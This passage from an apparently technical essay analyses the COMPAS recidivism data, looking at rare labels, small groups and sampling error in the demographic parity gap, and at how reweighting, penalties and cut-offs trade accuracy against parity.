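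The last two rows do change, because they combine reoffenders with other defendants. Across all races, the correction removes 623 people whom COMPAS had correctly rated as higher risk, but leaves all 1,282 whom it had wrongly rated as higher risk. The share of higher-risk ratings that were correct falls from 61 to 52 percent overall, and to below half among white defendants.

The demographic parity gap rises slightly, from 24.0 to 24.7 points. Its formula doesn't use the labels, but the error still affected the selection rates because ProPublica had used arrests to decide who stayed in the file. Adding reoffenders to a group raises its selection rate, because COMPAS rates reoffenders as higher risk more often than other people. The error raised both groups' rates by two or three points, so most of the effect cancelled out in the gap. An auditor who wants only the gap can avoid the problem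 by including everyone with a score, because measuring the gap doesn't require two years of follow-up.

The difference in base rates also changes little, from 12.1 to 12.6 points. Zhao and Gordon proved a minimum error for a tool with parity. That minimum depends on the difference in base rates, not on their level, so it changes little too.

The correction does reverse one comparison from the previous section, between the share of white defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk and the share who reoffended. Those shares were 35 and 39 percent in ProPublica's file, and are 32 and 30 percent in the corrected data. The share rated as higher risk now exceeds the share who reoffended in both groups, by nearly 14 percentage points for black defendants and less than 2 for white defendants. ProPublica's complaint that COMPAS underestimated white defendants still holds, because it was based on the share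 of white reoffenders rated as low risk. That share is 49 percent in the corrected data, compared with 28 percent for black reoffenders.

The corrected data weaken Northpointe's defence, which relied on higher-risk ratings being right about equally often for each race. The racial difference in how often they were right grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points. On a standard test for comparing two proportions, the original difference is borderline significant at the 5 percent level and the corrected one is clearly significant. The ratings were still right more often for black defendants, so the correction does not support ProPublica's case either.

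Barenstein also looked for the score at which reoffenders start to outnumber non-reoffenders. Reading from a graph, he put it just above 5 in ProPublica's data and just below 7 in the corrected data. ProPublica's cut-off of 5 was therefore close to the most accurate cut-off for its own data, but in the corrected data it flags many people who probably would not reoffend.

### Violent offences

Positive labels are much rarer in the data on violent reoffending, but the rate depends on the file used. ProPublica calculated its error rates for violent offences from 6,454 people, of whom 11.4 percent had a positive label. Barenstein notes that ProPublica never made this file readily available, although others can reconstruct it. The file ProPublica published has 4,743 people. Filtering leaves 4,020, of whom 16.2 percent have a positive label.

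The share is higher in the smaller file partly because ProPublica left out everyone whose new offence was not violent. Those people should have stayed in the file with a negative label, since they had not committed a new violent offence. A model trained on the published file therefore learns to distinguish violent reoffenders from people with no new offence, rather than to predict violence among everyone a court might release.

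This affects some of the research on the downsides of parity. The filtered file contains 1,918 black and 1,459 white defendants, a total of 3,377, which is exactly the number in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' study of Broward County. If they used this file, as the match suggests, their estimates of violent risk are probably too high for both races. The base rates of 21 and 12 percent in the later analysis of the Broward data are also well above the 14 and 9 percent in the larger violent file.

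Both violent files also include reoffenders whose screening came too late. Barenstein didn't correct them, but a rough estimate is possible. In the general file, 31 percent of the two-year reoffenders should not have been there. If the same was true of the 736 violent reoffenders, about 510 would remain, and the base rate would be about 8 percent. (The larger file has a further flaw that works in the other direction. ProPublica did not remove people for whom it could find no case information, which may make the rate look lower than it is.)

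The larger violent file can reasonably be called extremely imbalanced. Negative labels outnumber positive ones by nearly 8 to 1, and perhaps by 11 to 1 after a correction. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for 89 percent of the people in it, compared with 55 percent in the general file. The case is weaker for the smaller violent file, where the ratio is 5 to 1, and four of the datasets in Le Quy and colleagues' survey are more imbalanced.

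The choice of which label to call positive also matters more in the larger violent file. Zafar and colleagues treated not reoffending as the positive outcome, which in their data raises the positive share only from 47 to 53 percent. In the violent file, the same choice would raise it from 11 to 89 percent. The imbalance would be just as large, but a reader who saw only the phrase "rare positives" would be mistaken about which outcome was rare.

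### Groups of 31 and 11

The general file's racial make-up is extremely imbalanced. After filtering, the file contains 3,175 black defendants, 31 Asian defendants and 11 Native American defendants, or about 289 black defendants for every Native American one. It also has about four men for every woman. These imbalances in race and sex do not make the reoffending label rare.

Estimates for small groups are also very uncertain. If half of a large population would get a higher-risk rating, the share in a random sample of 11 could easily be 30 percentage points too high or too low. In a sample of 3,175, the error would rarely exceed two points.

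ProPublica's regression, which adjusted for age, criminal history and other factors, estimated that black defendants' odds of a higher score were 1.6 times those of white defendants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 to 1.8. For Native American defendants the estimate was 4 times the odds of white defendants, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 18, so the data are compatible with no disparity.

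Researchers usually avoid the problem by leaving these groups out or merging them. Lee and Sayer analysed only black and white defendants because the other groups were too small. Zhao and colleagues merged everyone who was not black, which gave them two groups of 3,175 and 2,997 people, so they could call the data balanced by race. Sahyouni and colleagues used the same split to compare their method with earlier ones, but they complain that it hides differences among the other groups, and they also ran tests with the separate categories.

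When a label is rare and a group is small, error rates become almost meaningless. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two in the violent file of 4,020 people. At that file's overall base rate, a group of 11 people would contain one or two violent reoffenders. With only one reoffender, the true positive rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. The demographic parity gap is slightly more reliable, because the selection rate uses all 11 people.

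### Whether to use the data at all

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) went back to ProPublica's original database before Barenstein did. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, they rebuilt the datasets from it to check the quality of the information and to create new variables. They wanted to work out how Northpointe calculates its scores. Barenstein thinks they may have avoided ProPublica's error in the process, but they did not point it out.

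Rudin and her co-authors noticed defendants whose scores made little sense. Some had many prior offences but a low score. Others had a high score despite having no prior offences and facing a nonviolent charge. The researchers suggested that ProPublica's data might be missing part of the criminal history of these high-scoring defendants. If so, the regressions that compared black and white defendants with similar records relied on incomplete criminal histories.

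Barenstein lists smaller faults. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of at the screening, so the file overstates everyone's age by one to three years. It is also unclear what happened to people who left Florida. Someone who committed an offence in another state may well be labelled as not having reoffended.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that researchers should stop using the data as a general test of fairness methods, partly because of problems with the label. They note that the follow-up periods differ between people with and without a new arrest, and that two years is long enough to include arrests after the original case has closed, when the person is no longer awaiting trial. They also note, as others have, that detention hides what people would have done if free and that arrests are an imperfect measure of offending.

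Bao and colleagues also question the racial categories. The sheriff's office recorded "Hispanic" as a race, although it is usually treated as an ethnicity, and had no category for Pacific Islanders. They cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except the people they designated as black. An auditor can calculate the demographic parity gap without outcome labels but needs to know each defendant's group, so unreliable records of race affect it directly.

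Their explanation for why researchers keep using the data is convincing. Researchers testing a new method need a dataset with people and demographic groups, and COMPAS is free and famous. Authors sometimes add an experiment in less than a week, while reviewers are waiting for a reply. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors risk rejection if they leave it out. One member of the team had reviewed papers on several occasions that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as positive.

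Sahyouni and colleagues cite this critique and say that they use COMPAS only to allow comparison with earlier work, which is the practice that Bao and colleagues want to end. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats the advice to avoid COMPAS when demonstrating new methods, but also credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness.

Bao and colleagues think researchers can still use criminal justice data, but recommend that they work with people who know how the courts produce it. They also suggest that reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation when a paper only needs to show how a method behaves. Simulation suits questions about rare labels particularly well, because the researcher can set the base rates and knows every true outcome.

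## Simulations and calculations: the gap when positive labels are rare

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 3 percent in A and 1 percent in B. Then 30 people in A and 10 in B have a positive label. The table compares three models.

| Model | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Gap | Accuracy | Positive labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 30 | 10 | 2 points | 100% | 40 of 40 |
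| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| Perfect information, but must satisfy parity | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 20 of 40 |

The model that flags nobody is useless, but it has no demographic parity gap and classifies 1,960 of the 2,000 people correctly. An auditor who looked only at accuracy and the gap might prefer it to the perfect predictor.

Someone who knew every label and had to satisfy parity could flag ten people with positive labels in each group. That lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but it misses two thirds of the positive labels in group A. Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't show the share of positive labels missed either. It requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.02. Errors this rare can still be serious, for example if each missed label is an undetected cancer.

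### Two points or three to one

The perfect predictor's gap of 0.02 looks small, but it flags group A three times as often as group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.33, far below four-fifths. (If not being flagged counts as selection, the rates are 97 and 99 percent and the ratio is 0.98.)

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, compared the two kinds of measure. They subtract the ratio from 1, so that zero means parity on both scales. Then

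1 − lower/higher = (higher − lower)/higher

so the ratio measure is the difference divided by the higher rate. The higher rate cannot exceed 1, so the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. A limit of 0.05 on the ratio measure therefore also keeps the difference below 0.05. But a limit of 0.05 on the difference allows any ratio at all, since a model that flags 5 percent of one group and nobody in the other would pass.

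The choice matters more when the rates are low. Yeh and colleagues prove that if both rates lie between a and b, a difference of d corresponds to a ratio measure between d/b and d/(a + d). For rates between 0.01 and 0.1, a difference of 0.02 means a ratio measure of 0.2 to 0.67. For rates between 0.3 and 0.6, roughly where the COMPAS selection rates lie, it means one of 0.03 to 0.06.

They also drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models and ran them on the COMPAS data, comparing error rates and accuracy but not selection rates. Without race as an input, the differences in error rates stayed within a narrower range, but the ratio measure could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference without any effort to make it fair. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five teams that had used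 the difference in training why they chose it, and all five said that earlier papers had used it.

The ratio also has weaknesses when labels are rare. It can depend on a handful of people, and it is undefined if the model flags nobody. Yeh and colleagues set their measure to zero in that case, so the useless model passes their test too. The difference is also easier to interpret than the ratio, since a gap of 0.02 means that the model flags two more people per hundred in one group than in the other. It seems best to publish both groups' selection rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

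### How large a test set the gap needs

An auditor usually has only a sample of the people a model will judge. If the selection rates are s₀ and s₁ in samples of n₀ and n₁ people, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√[ s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀ + s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ ]

With rates of 0.03 in group A and 0.01 in group B, and 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. With 100 people per group, the standard error is about 2 points, as large as the gap itself, and the interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9. The model would flag about three people in group A and one in group B. In more than a fifth of such samples, it would flag no more people in group A than in group B.

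The gap is much easier to estimate when positive labels are common. Selection rates of 60 and 20 percent also have a ratio of three to one, and with 100 people per group their 40-point gap has a standard error of only 6 points.

Taking the absolute value also makes chance differences in either direction count as a gap. A model that flagged exactly 2 percent of each population would show an average gap of about 1.5 percentage points in samples of 100 per group.

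Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose replacing fixed thresholds for the gap with a statistical test. For large groups, they use a confidence interval like the one above. If either group has fewer than 30 flagged people or fewer than 30 unflagged people, they use a Bayesian method instead. It simulates many pairs of selection rates compatible with the data and reports the range of gaps they produce. With 1,000 people per group, the perfect predictor flags only 10 people in group B, which is too few for the large-sample test.

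They also calculate the smallest group in which an auditor could find evidence that a model flags people too rarely. If a model gives 10 percent of people a positive prediction, or flag, the group needs at least 35 members, none of them flagged. Even at a 10 percent flag rate, a group of 35 would have no flags about 2.5 percent of the time. For a model that flags 2 percent of people, the group would need more than 180 members. Flagging a group too often is easier to detect, since two flags in a group of ten would be surprising if the model flags only 2 percent of people. This helps auditors in criminal justice, where being flagged is the harm.

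Smaller samples make real audits less reliable. In *Access Denied* (2025), cutting audit samples by 70 percent reduced the share of fairness estimates inside the original confidence interval from 100 to 68 percent. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that reporting the uncertainty is not enough, because someone must still decide whether to change the model, keep monitoring it or collect more data.

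### Every possible set of results

Differences in error rates are even harder to estimate when labels are rare. With 1,000 people in each of the two groups, the true positive rates are based on only 30 and 10 people with positive labels. If the model found 70 percent of positive labels in both groups, the standard error of the difference between those rates would be 17 percentage points.

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied this problem without using a particular model or dataset. They took 56 imaginary people and listed every way to divide them by group, label and prediction, which gives 553,270,671 combinations. For each combination, they calculated six fairness measures as differences between the groups. They then looked at how each measure's distribution changed with the share of positive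 labels and the share of people in each group. The table gives their results for four measures.

| Property | Selection rates | True or false positive rates | Share of flagged people with a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution unaffected by the share of positive labels | No | No | No |
| Distribution unaffected by group sizes | No | Yes | No |
| Takes many different values even at extreme ratios | Yes | No | No |
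| Symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaves the same whichever label is rare | Yes | No | No |
| Behaves the same whichever group is small | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance of exactly zero stays nearly constant | Yes | No | No |
| When undefined | A group is empty | A group has nobody with the relevant label | The model flags nobody in a group |

The extreme case where each group has only one person with a positive label explains most of the table. The difference in true positive rates can then only be −1, 0 or 1. It is zero whenever the model predicts a positive label for both of these people or for neither, which makes perfect fairness look easy to achieve. The selection rates can still take many values.

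Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that the demographic parity gap is among the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. But they treat every combination as equally likely, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption, so their imaginary models flag half of all people on average, even if only 2 of the 56 have a positive label. Real models trained on rare labels tend to flag very few people. Both selection rates are then close to zero and the gap shrinks, an effect the enumeration leaves out.

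In an experiment with real models, researchers drew sets of 1,100 people from the Adult income data, with the share of positive labels ranging from 1 to 99 percent, and trained six kinds of model. The demographic parity gap was more stable than the differences in error rates. But in the sets with 1 percent positive labels, logistic regression found only 4 percent of the positives on average, and random forests found 3 percent. A model that flags almost nobody will have a stable gap. Men and women in these sets also had equal base rates, so the experiment couldn't show whether the gap stays informative when base rates differ.

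The gap is therefore reliable for rare labels in the limited sense that an auditor can nearly always calculate it and one person's result will rarely change it from 0 to 1. To judge whether a small gap is meaningful, the auditor also needs to know how many people the model flagged.

### Giving rare labels more weight

Weighting labels in inverse proportion to their frequency would hardly affect training on the general COMPAS file, but it matters much more when positive labels are rare. If 2 percent of labels are positive, each positive example counts 49 times as much as a negative one, so a model that flags nobody no longer does well in training.

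This has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. Write p for the overall base rate and r for someone's risk of a positive label. After weighting, a positive label for this person has a weight of r/p and a negative one a weight of (1 − r)/(1 − p). The model flags the person if

r/p > (1 − r)/(1 − p)

which simplifies to r > p. The cut-off falls from 0.5 to the overall base rate, here 0.02, provided that the model estimates risks well.

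Lowering the cut-off flags more people and can either widen or narrow the gap. In the two invented cases below, the base rate is 3 percent in group A and 1 percent in group B. Each group has 1,000 people, and anyone not in the table has zero risk.

| Case | A, risk 60% | A, risk 5% | B, risk 60% | B, risk 5% | Gap, ordinary | Gap, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider gap | 10 | 480 | 5 | 140 | 0.5 points | 34.5 points |
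| Narrower gap | 40 | 120 | 5 | 140 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

In both cases, the ordinary model flags only people with a 60 percent risk, while the weighted model also flags those with a 5 percent risk. In the first case, almost half of group A has a 5 percent risk, so weighting makes the gap far wider than the difference in base rates. In the second case, group A's extra risk is concentrated in a few people whom the ordinary model already flags.

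Accuracy falls from 98 to 70 percent in the first case and from 98 to 87 percent in the second. The loss may be worthwhile, because the weighted model finds all 40 positive labels, whereas the ordinary model would find on average 9 in the first case and 27 in the second. But the weighted scores are no longer calibrated. A person with a risk of 5 percent would get a score of about 0.72, which a judge or doctor could badly misread.

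Kamiran and Calders proposed weighting each person in the training data by group and label. Each weight is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. In the 3 and 1 percent example, a positive label has a weight of 2/3 in group A and 2 in group B. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 2 percent. The method removes the base-rate difference from the training data but does not make positive labels any less rare overall.

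Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested these weights on simulated health data in which between 7 and 14 percent of people had a condition. They varied one group's size and how common the condition was in it. When the base rates differed, the weights brought the selection rates closer together, but partly by making the model flag fewer people in the group with more cases. The effect was greatest when that group was a minority. The share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent narrowing of the gap in miss rates came from this increase, not from finding more cases in the other group.

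Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy and the gap would have seen only an improvement. The simulated labels were accurate, so the extra missed cases were a real harm. The weights might help instead if doctors had screened one group less often and therefore recorded too few of its cases.

### Bank fraud

*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) uses data that closely resemble the 3 and 1 percent example. An earlier team generated this synthetic data from real bank records. Of the 900,000 customers in the training set, 1.1 percent were fraudulent and 4.3 percent were in the older age group. The fraud rates were 3.5 percent for older customers and 1.0 percent for younger ones. Yalcin and colleagues call such data doubly imbalanced, because both a label and a group are rare.

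They measured fairness by dividing the share of older customers flagged for fraud by the share of younger ones, and treated values from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. A perfect predictor would have a ratio of 3.5. An ordinary logistic regression was 99 percent accurate but found almost no fraud, and its ratio was 53. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged fewer than 20 of the 100,000 test customers. If it flagged seven older customers and three younger ones, the ratio would be about 52, but the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two shares, would be less than 0.2 percentage points. A support vector machine flagged nobody, so its ratio was undefined.

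The researchers then resampled the training data to see which imbalance caused the problem. When they equalised only the sizes of the age groups, four of the five models flagged nobody. When they made half of the customers in each age group fraudulent, all five models flagged people, and the ratios fell to between 1.10 and 1.31, even though the groups still had very different sizes. This is good evidence that the rarity of the fraud label stopped the models from flagging anyone.

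The experiment is weaker evidence about fairness because making half of each group fraudulent also removed the base-rate difference, so it can't separate the effects of rare labels from those of unequal base rates. The test data are also doubtful. According to the paper, 1.1 percent of test customers were fraudulent in every comparison, but 77 percent of the logistic regression's flags were correct after the researchers balanced both labels and groups. If fraud were that rare in the test set and the other reported results were right, only about 3 percent of the flags would have been correct. The ratios for the ordinary models therefore probably come from balanced test data, from which we can learn little about real customers.

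A later experiment shows that small test sets can make models look fairer than they are. Yalcin and colleagues searched for the mixture of labels and groups that gave the best combination of fairness and performance, using test sets of 1,000 customers. If these sets kept the original proportions, each contained about 43 older customers and 11 cases of fraud. The ten tuned models had ratios between 0.93 and 1.01 on these sets. On 100,000 customers, nine of the ten ratios fell below 0.8, and that of one logistic regression dropped from 1.00 to 0.23. The only model that stayed in the acceptable range flagged about three quarters of all customers.

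The paper describes the decline as expected and acceptable, but the decline puts most of the models outside the paper's own limits. A ratio below 1 also means these models flagged older customers less often than younger ones, even though fraud was 3.5 times as common among older customers.

### Court records from Wisconsin

Unequal base rates and group sizes can also affect the gap when labels are common. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) collected about 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin courts. The defendant reoffended within two years in 42 percent of these cases, close to the share in the general COMPAS file. The base rates were 46 percent for black defendants and 40 percent for white defendants. The data also contain 63,862 cases with Native American defendants, compared with 11 such defendants in the filtered COMPAS file.

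The researchers trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, without using race as an input. The gap between black and white defendants was 2.8 points for logistic regression and 4.7 points for XGBoost, both smaller than the base-rate difference of 6.1 points. In the COMPAS scores, the gap was twice the base-rate difference, so the gap can be either smaller or larger than the difference in base rates.

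They then removed cases from the training data to create five versions:

- far fewer white defendants than black ones
- equal numbers of each
- equal base rates
- a base-rate difference of 12 points
- equal numbers of black and white defendants with each label

The last version, which equalises both group sizes and base rates, produced the least fair models. Li and colleagues call this surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

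Part of the reason may be that race was not an input to the models. They predicted from age, sex, type of offence and criminal history, which can differ between the groups even if the training labels are balanced. Removing white defendants to create this version, until their base rate matched the higher rate for black defendants, also raised the overall share of positive labels. That acts like lowering the cut-off, which can widen the gap.

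Training a separate model for each race had a much larger effect. With logistic regression, the gap rose from 2.8 to 16.3 points, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points for black defendants and fell by 0.3 points for white defendants. When labels are this common, many people have a risk close to 0.5, so small changes in a model can reverse many decisions without much effect on accuracy.

More training data did not reliably reduce the gap either. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 cases did not change the gap for logistic regression, and XGBoost's gap was smallest with the smallest training set. A larger test set does make the estimate of the gap more precise.

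### Which effects apply to COMPAS

The Wisconsin results are the most relevant to the general COMPAS file, where positive labels are about as common and a model that flagged nobody could be detected by its low accuracy. Weighting the labels would move the cut-off only from 0.50 to 0.45. In the larger violent file, such a model could not be detected by its accuracy, and weighting would move the cut-off to 0.11. A model could then flag a defendant for violence despite a nearly nine in ten chance that the defendant would commit no violent offence.

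Rare labels can make the gap deceptively small only for models trained on the violent labels, not for COMPAS. Northpointe's scores do not depend on how common the label is in ProPublica's file, and their gap for violence was 21 points. A perfect predictor of the violent labels would have a gap of only 5 points, and a model that flagged only the few people with a risk above 0.5 could have an even smaller gap.

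Sampling error affects both files, but to different degrees. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 30 percent of the general file, or about 1,100 black and 740 white defendants. With selection rates like those of COMPAS, the gap would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the 24-point gap, but it could easily explain a change of one or two points from one random split to another. In a violent test set of similar size, only about 65 white defendants would have a positive label. If the model identified half of the violent reoffenders in each group, the difference in true positive rates would have a standard error of between 7 and 8 points.

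Ash, Goel and colleagues have since released the Wisconsin records with labels for violent reoffending in *WCLD*. Researchers could use these records to study rare labels and unequal base rates together, with far more defendants than in the violent COMPAS file.

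## Training experiments: imposing parity on COMPAS predictions

Developers can try to reduce the demographic parity gap by changing the training data, changing the quantity that training minimises, or leaving the model alone and changing the cut-offs that turn its scores into predictions. Researchers have tried all three on the COMPAS data, and the accuracy they lost ranges from nothing measurable to more than ten percentage points. Much of that difference seems to come from whether the method is allowed to use a defendant's race when it makes a prediction.

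Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) give the fullest set of figures in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. They studied how an organisation can choose among models while cases are still arriving, and trained 18 candidate models on each of several datasets. For COMPAS they used data on the 5,278 black and white defendants left after ProPublica's filters, 3,166 for training and 2,112 for testing. The models used age, sex, prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences and the seriousness of the charge to predict a new offence within two years. None used the COMPAS score, and most did not use race.

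Five of the models had no fairness constraint.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.05% | 26.20 |
| Decision tree, at most three questions per person | 67.00% | 23.92 |
| Gradient boosting, with race as an input | 66.95% | 23.00 |
| Gradient boosting | 66.48% | 22.20 |
| Random forest | 66.34% | 22.92 |

The most accurate of these models classifies 15 more people correctly than the least accurate, out of 2,112. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, so the test can't show which model is most accurate. The gaps vary more, from 22 to 26 points, and all are well above the base-rate difference of about 13 points. A developer could reduce the gap by four points by switching from logistic regression to gradient boosting, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

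Removing race from the inputs to gradient boosting reduced the gap by less than a point. The other inputs must therefore differ a good deal between black and white defendants, which makes the gap hard to remove from any model that doesn't use race.

### Changing the data

The researchers tried gradient boosting with Kamiran and Calders's weights, which make race and reoffending unrelated in the training data. In ProPublica's general file, 46.6 percent of the 6,150 black and white defendants reoffended. If both groups had reoffended at that rate, 1,723 of the 3,696 black defendants would have reoffended. The actual number is 1,901, so each black defendant who reoffended gets a weight of 1,723/1,901, or 0.91.

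| Defendants | Actual number | Number if race made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, reoffended | 1,901 | 1,723 | 0.91 |
| Black, did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,973 | 1.10 |
| White, reoffended | 966 | 1,144 | 1.18 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,488 | 1,310 | 0.88 |

The weighted base rates are equal, but in Kher and colleagues' test the gap fell only from 22.2 to 19.6 points, and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.7 percent. Race was not an input to their model, so it had to give the same score to a black and a white defendant with the same age and record. The weights change what the model learns about a given record, but not how many people in each group have that record.

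### Changing the training objective

Logistic regression normally minimises a loss that is small when the model gave high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The researchers added a penalty to this loss:

η × (average score of black defendants − average score of white defendants)²

The developer chooses η, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the two groups' average scores are 0.52 and 0.39. Their squared difference is 0.017, so the penalty is 0.05 when η is 3 and 1.7 when η is 100. For comparison, a model that gave everybody a score of 0.5 would have an ordinary loss of 0.69. When η is 100, training will therefore bring the averages together even if the predictions become much less accurate.

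| Strength of penalty | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.05% | 26.20 |
| 3 | 66.00% | 19.15 |
| 10 | 63.49% | 15.04 |
| 30 | 61.51% | 13.07 |
| 100 | 57.53% | 6.39 |

Removing the first seven points of the demographic parity gap lowered accuracy by one point, and removing the next thirteen lowered it by another eight and a half. These models use race during training but not when they predict. They can therefore bring the groups' average predictions together only by ignoring differences between defendants that correlate with race, and some of those differences also predict reoffending.

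Even the strongest penalty left a gap of six points. The penalty acts on average scores, but the gap depends on the share of each group that scores above the cut-off, which can differ even when the averages are equal.

An accuracy of 57.5 percent is also only 4.6 percentage points higher than a model would get by flagging nobody. Such a model would be right 52.9 percent of the time, because 47.1 percent of defendants in the test data reoffended, and it would have no demographic parity gap.

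### Changing the cut-offs

A developer can change one cut-off that applies to everyone or set a separate one for each group. Kher and colleagues tried the first approach with gradient boosting, looking for the most accurate cut-off that kept the gap below a chosen limit. Accuracy was 58.4 percent with a gap of 6.1 points and 55.9 percent with a gap of 3.1 points. A single cut-off can shrink the gap this far only by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. These models were probably flagging very few people, since accuracy was falling towards the 52.9 percent that comes from flagging no one. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same people they used for testing, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new defendants.

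Using separate cut-offs sacrifices much less accuracy. In Flores and colleagues' counts for the COMPAS scores, keeping the cut-off at 5 for white defendants and raising it to 8 for black defendants would flag 33 percent of white defendants and 27 percent of black defendants. The gap would fall from 25 points to 6 and change direction. Based on the error rates at each cut-off, I estimate that overall accuracy would fall from about 66 percent to about 63. Gradient boosting with a single cut-off had a gap of the same size but was right only 58 percent of the time.

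Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe a method from Feldman and others that gives exact parity without a search for cut-offs. It replaces each score with the person's rank within their own group. A black defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of black defendants gets the same new score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90 percent of white defendants. One cut-off on the new scores then flags the same share of each group, which in effect applies a separate cut-off to each group's old scores.

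Northpointe already does something similar for sex, since it ranks men and women separately when it assigns the ten COMPAS scores. That may be why women with a score of 7 reoffended only about as often as men with a 5.

### The price of each point

Kher and colleagues score each model by its accuracy minus λ times its gap, where λ is the number of points of accuracy a decision-maker would give up to remove one point of gap. Eight of their 18 COMPAS models score highest for some value of λ. The table lists these models and shows how much accuracy each loses per point of gap removed, compared with the row above. The last row is a rule that flags nobody, which was not one of their models.

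| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Accuracy lost per point of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.05% | 26.20 | |
| Decision tree | 67.00% | 23.92 | 0.02 |
| Gradient boosting with race | 66.95% | 23.00 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression, penalty of 3 | 66.00% | 19.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient boosting, changed cut-off | 64.63% | 15.52 | 0.38 |
| Gradient boosting, changed cut-off | 63.07% | 12.58 | 0.53 |
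| Gradient boosting, changed cut-off | 58.38% | 6.12 | 0.73 |
| Gradient boosting, changed cut-off | 55.87% | 3.06 | 0.82 |
| Flag nobody | 52.9% | 0 | 0.97 |

The accuracy lost per point of gap removed has to rise from row to row, because the table leaves out every model that would break the pattern, but the size of the loss is informative. Removing the first three points of gap barely lowers accuracy. Reducing the gap to about the size of the base-rate difference lowers accuracy by four points, which means 84 more mistakes among the 2,112 people in the test. Someone willing to give up nearly a full point of accuracy for each point of gap removed should stop predicting altogether.

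Except for gradient boosting with race, the models in the table treat people with the same record alike, whatever their race. None of the 18 models uses separate cut-offs for each group, so these accuracy losses don't apply to that approach. The researchers left such models out because, on three of their other datasets, parity with separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, leaving no trade-off to study. They don't give a figure for COMPAS.

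### Combining methods

In *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction* (2025), Farayola, Tal and colleagues got far better results on the same 5,278 defendants. They tested six standard methods, alone and in 20 combinations, and ran each experiment ten times. They repeated the tests on data about people released from Catalan prisons in 2015, whom the authorities had assessed with a tool called RisCanvi. The table shows the six single methods and three of the combinations.

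| Method | COMPAS gap (points) | COMPAS accuracy | RisCanvi gap (points) | RisCanvi accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 68% | 5.9 | 72% |
| Reweighing (data) | 9.7 | 66% | 4.6 | 71% |
| Disparate impact remover (data) | 28.4 | 67% | 7.9 | 71% |
| Exponentiated gradient (training) | 3.6 | 67% | 8.2 | 71% |
| Adversarial learning (training) | 5.3 | 66% | 6.4 | 71% |
| Equalised odds (predictions) | 4.0 | 64% | 1.6 | 70% |
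| Reject option (predictions) | 27.0 | 68% | 7.9 | 71% |
| Remover + adversarial | 0.9 | 67% | 7.6 | 72% |
| Remover + adversarial + reject option | 3.0 | 68% | 3.1 | 66% |
| Remover + adversarial + equalised odds | 3.8 | 66% | 1.0 | 72% |

The disparate impact remover adjusts the inputs so that their distributions match across groups. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models under a parity constraint and chooses among them at random. The reject option changes predictions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group.

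In Farayola and colleagues' study of COMPAS, several methods reduced the gap from 25 points to 4 or less, and accuracy fell by between zero and four points. Reaching a gap of that size lowered the accuracy of Kher and colleagues' models by eleven points. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Farayola and colleagues' methods could use race. The reject option and the equalised odds method need each person's group to change a prediction, and the data for the other methods included race. The results for reweighing fit this explanation, since it removed 15 points of the gap in Farayola and colleagues' study but fewer than three in Kher and colleagues', where the model did not have race as an input.

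The two studies differ in other ways. Farayola and colleagues gave their models the COMPAS risk category as an input and resampled the data to balance the labels.

The equalised odds method produces a low parity gap here because the model is weak, even though the method targets error rates and not selection rates. The gap under equalised odds is the difference between TPR and FPR multiplied by the difference in base rates (see the proofs). With labels split about evenly, a model with 64 percent accuracy has a TPR about 0.28 higher than its FPR. Multiplying this by the base-rate difference of 0.13 gives a gap of about 3.6 points.

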